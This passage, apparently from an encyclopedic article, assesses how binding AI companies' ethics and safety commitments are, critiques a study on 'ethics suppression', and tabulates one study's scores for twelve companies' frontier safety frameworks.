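No written promise about future conduct is known to have stopped either parent company from doing what it wanted. Google could rewrite its AI principles on its own, DeepMind's founders had only a secret agreement, and LeCun had only an understanding with his employer. The terms that held were licences on work already released. Anyone may keep using AlphaFold 2 and its database, and people who downloaded Llama 2 keep their rights under its licence.

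Governments have begun to add some outside pressure. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its published safety framework. Alphabet took in that much about every minute and a half in 2024, so the publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Google signed it in 2025 and Meta refused.

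### Comparisons across companies

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that competition produced ethics suppression at all four. Ethics suppression means that a company keeps its review teams and principles while they lose influence over decisions. The idea resembles Merton's account of rules that outlive their purpose.

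The evidence is thin, however. The study included only companies with both a documented controversy over AI ethics and strong competitive pressure. It cannot show that one causes the other, because it has no companies with only one of the two. One researcher coded public documents without scoring them. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still counted the company as support for the argument, so it is hard to see what would have counted against it.

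The dates also make it harder to blame ChatGPT for drift at Google. The main evidence is the departure of two leaders of Google's ethics team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. Google said Gebru had resigned, and she said it had fired her. The dispute began over a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google already used in its search engine, so Google's own product is the likelier cause.

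Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They covered the 12 companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. Six others had promised one but not published it, so the sample leaves out some of the worst performers. The 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and fall into four equally weighted groups. One group, risk governance, covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

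| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the low marks are not due only to an impossible standard. Google DeepMind scored badly on governance partly because it referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming any. Meta scored better than its reputation would suggest because its framework describes scenarios in which a model might cause a catastrophe.

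These scores rate documents, not conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released a model without the report its framework had promised. They scored the version of Anthropic's policy that still included the promise to pause. They disclose that their organization, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. Another project, AI Lab Watch, scored companies on a wider range of behaviour and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

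The scores are little evidence that having a rich parent company makes a laboratory's written commitments worse. The five companies that mainly develop AI (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Magic and Cohere) average about 20% overall, and the seven larger businesses average about 18%. The governance averages are 23% and 22%, respectively. Anthropic and OpenAI stand out from the other companies, and they are the two with a trust or a foundation above the company.

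Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge their risks relative to what competitors have already released. If one of them lowers its standard, the others may then lower theirs without violating their own frameworks. A laboratory could drift this way even if it had no product.
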